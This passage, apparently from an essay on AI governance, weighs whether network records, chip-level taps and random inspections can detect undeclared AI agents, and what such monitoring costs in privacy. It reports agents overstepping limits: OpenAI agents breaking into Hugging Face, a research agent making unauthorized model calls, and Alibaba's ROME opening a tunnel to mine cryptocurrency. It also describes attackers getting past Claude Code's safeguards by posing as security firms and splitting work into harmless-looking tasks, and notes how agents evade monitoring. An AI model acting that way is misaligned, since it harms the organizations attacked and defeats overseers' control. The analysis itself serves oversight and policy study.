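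*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) does include deployment, and it bases its scheme on the difference between declared and undeclared use. AI companies and cloud providers would confidentially report their large computing clusters and what they use them for. Inspectors would then check that the reports are true and complete, looking for unreported work in known data centers and for hidden data centers.

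The scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, so an agent on a single server would fall far below the threshold. Baker and colleagues see this limit as partly an advantage because it leaves less room for government overreach, but they acknowledge that a small deployment could also be dangerous.

In this scheme, cloud records can also help show who is to blame for a violation. Baker and colleagues expect a cloud provider to notice a customer's violation sooner than a foreign inspector would. If the provider reports it, the customer is probably to blame, whereas a failure to report it could suggest that the provider was involved.

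### Secret observation and taps installed with consent

Baker and colleagues include national intelligence, including signals intelligence, among their six layers of verification. Intelligence agencies don't need the other country's cooperation, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think intelligence can help expose sites that a country didn't declare, but they don't expect it to give reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centers.

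If the operator agrees to a tap, both sides can inspect the device, and analysts don't have to infer content from sizes and timing. Baker and colleagues describe taps that record a sample of the data passing between chips, which analysts then compare with the declared work. The samples are useful only if the data is unencrypted or the operator shares the key.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a design that would also cover deployed models:

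1. A tap on the servers' network link computes hashes of everything that passes. A hash is a short code that changes if any of the data changes.
2. Only the hashes leave the building. The operator keeps the data itself, or the means to reproduce it exactly.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure set of computers on the site.
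4. Those computers rerun the model on the recorded input, check that the output matches, and test whether the use was allowed. Normally they release only a minimal result.

Random checks can work here because a violator who wants to stay hidden has to avoid being caught even once. If the inspectors check a share q of all model calls, the chance that they examine at least one of n forbidden calls is

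1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If inspectors checked one call in 10,000 and an agent made 20,000 forbidden calls, they would have an 86% chance of examining at least one of them. They would still have to recognize it as forbidden. Cankaya regards using an approved model for a banned purpose as the hardest violation to detect.

False alarms remain a problem because even a rate of 0.009% would produce 90 per million workloads, and Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions a day. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as cheating, but accepting every excuse would make cheating safer.

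These systems are not ready to use. Cankaya's paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks specialists to find mistakes in it. Harack and colleagues judge that compliance with rules on data-center computing cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. The taps also all sit inside data centers that a country has opened to inspection, so they would miss an agent running on private hardware elsewhere.

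### How investigators discovered real cases

Network records were not the decisive evidence in any of the following cases, as far as the published accounts show.

| Case | What happened | Evidence that revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (2025) | Agents attacked about 30 organizations | The model provider's view of its own service |
| SesameOp (2025) | Malware used OpenAI's service to pass messages | Files on the infected machines |
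| RSIGym experiment (2026) | A research agent made unauthorized model calls | The agent's actions and service records |
| CrowdStrike's customer (2026) | Employees' machines ran unapproved agents | Software on the machines and an approval list |

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic considers Chinese state-sponsored. The attackers told the coding agent Claude Code that they worked for security firms, and divided the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved the main steps. The sustained activity led Anthropic to detect the operation in mid-September 2025, and it spent the next ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts.

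Some of Anthropic's evidence resembles traffic analysis. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, and the model read far more data than it wrote. An on-path observer might have measured both. But many harmless agents also work quickly and read more than they write, so these signs suggested an agent rather than an attack. Anthropic could also read the requests and link them to accounts.

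An AI provider's view is also limited. Anthropic notes that it could see only the use of Claude. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a later attack on the Mexican government that combined Claude with an OpenAI model. They also cite an experiment in which splitting the work of writing malicious code between two models raised the success rate from 3% with a single model to 43%. When an attacker uses models from two AI providers, neither provider sees the whole operation, but the attacker's internet provider might see connections to both. This is one of the better arguments for keeping network records.

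A program can connect to a model company without being an AI agent, as the SesameOp malware did. Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes how the attackers left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account. The program on the victim's machine collected the commands, ran them and posted the results there. One component had "OpenAIAgent" in its name, but no model was choosing the actions. OpenAI confirmed that the account had made only limited calls to its service.

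The attackers had been inside the victim's network for several months before Microsoft's investigators arrived. The investigators found the malware by looking for developer tools that had loaded unusual libraries. OpenAI then identified the account and the key. Microsoft also published a search that lists which programs on a company's machines connect to OpenAI, and on how many days. The program's name is useful because an unfamiliar system tool is more suspicious than a browser, but an internet provider can't see that name.

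Other malware does use a model. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency team documented in 2025 and which asks a language model for commands during an attack. Google found PROMPTFLUX, which asks Gemini every hour to rewrite the malware's code. Hourly calls might be regular enough for a beacon detector to notice, but the traffic is encrypted, so someone could read the instruction only in the program itself or at the provider.

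A correct alarm can also go unanswered. *Deviant Machines* (2026) recounts how OpenAI agents that were still in training broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face's security system linked the early signs of the attack, but gave the alert too low a priority and didn't call the staff on duty. A system that raised 111 false alarms for every real one would make such mistakes more likely.

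Network records are probably most useful when an agent makes a connection it should never make. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* mentions ROME, an agent built by Alibaba that opened an unauthorized tunnel to an outside machine and diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency. Checking its connections against a list of permitted destinations could have revealed the tunnel. That check requires knowing where the agent is supposed to connect, which its owner knows but an internet provider doesn't.

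### Is the search worth the loss of privacy?

A general search for a few undeclared agents would have to examine everyone's use of AI. In the opening example, it would also list 99,990 customers without a target agent as suspects. A record of when someone uses a model is personal information, and the same traffic can reveal the topic of a conversation or the websites an agent visits. Checking an alarm would be even more intrusive, because an investigator would probably need the customer's account records or prompts. This monitoring might lead some people to stop asking models about their health or politics.

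The search would also tend to catch the wrong people. Someone determined to hide an agent can use a VPN or run the model privately, while an ordinary customer with a translation script has no reason to do either.

Supporters can reply that agents have already attacked dozens of organizations in a single campaign, and that nobody monitors the use of a self-hosted model. They may also propose narrower searches, such as a targeted search that begins with people whom other evidence already implicates. Searching only the 200 suspects described earlier would reduce the number of people wrongly flagged from 100,000 to one or two, but it would miss any agent that nobody suspected.

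A minimized search, like the bulk analysis described earlier, would keep only the alarms. This reduces what an agency could misuse or leak, but it does not protect people whom the classifier wrongly flags.

An audited search lets someone else check what the searchers do. Cankaya's design allows unusually thorough checking because the data center's operator sees everything the inspectors receive. But the operator must be able to produce old traffic, including customers' prompts, whenever the inspectors ask. Cankaya considers it a strength that inspectors could search these records again with better software, though customers might reasonably see the records as a permanent archive of their conversations.

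Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. Their safeguards include limiting verification to very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Neither would do much to limit a search of household connections, because such a search inherently involves small-scale activity and one government could carry it out alone.

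Much of the disagreement is about whether a less intrusive method could find the same agents. If an agent uses a commercial model, investigators can usually send the provider a legal request about particular accounts, which would reveal more and expose fewer people. No such alternative exists for self-hosted agents, but they also leave the weakest network evidence. With today's detectors, the case for screening everyone is therefore poor, and considerably weaker than the case for checking a short list of suspects.
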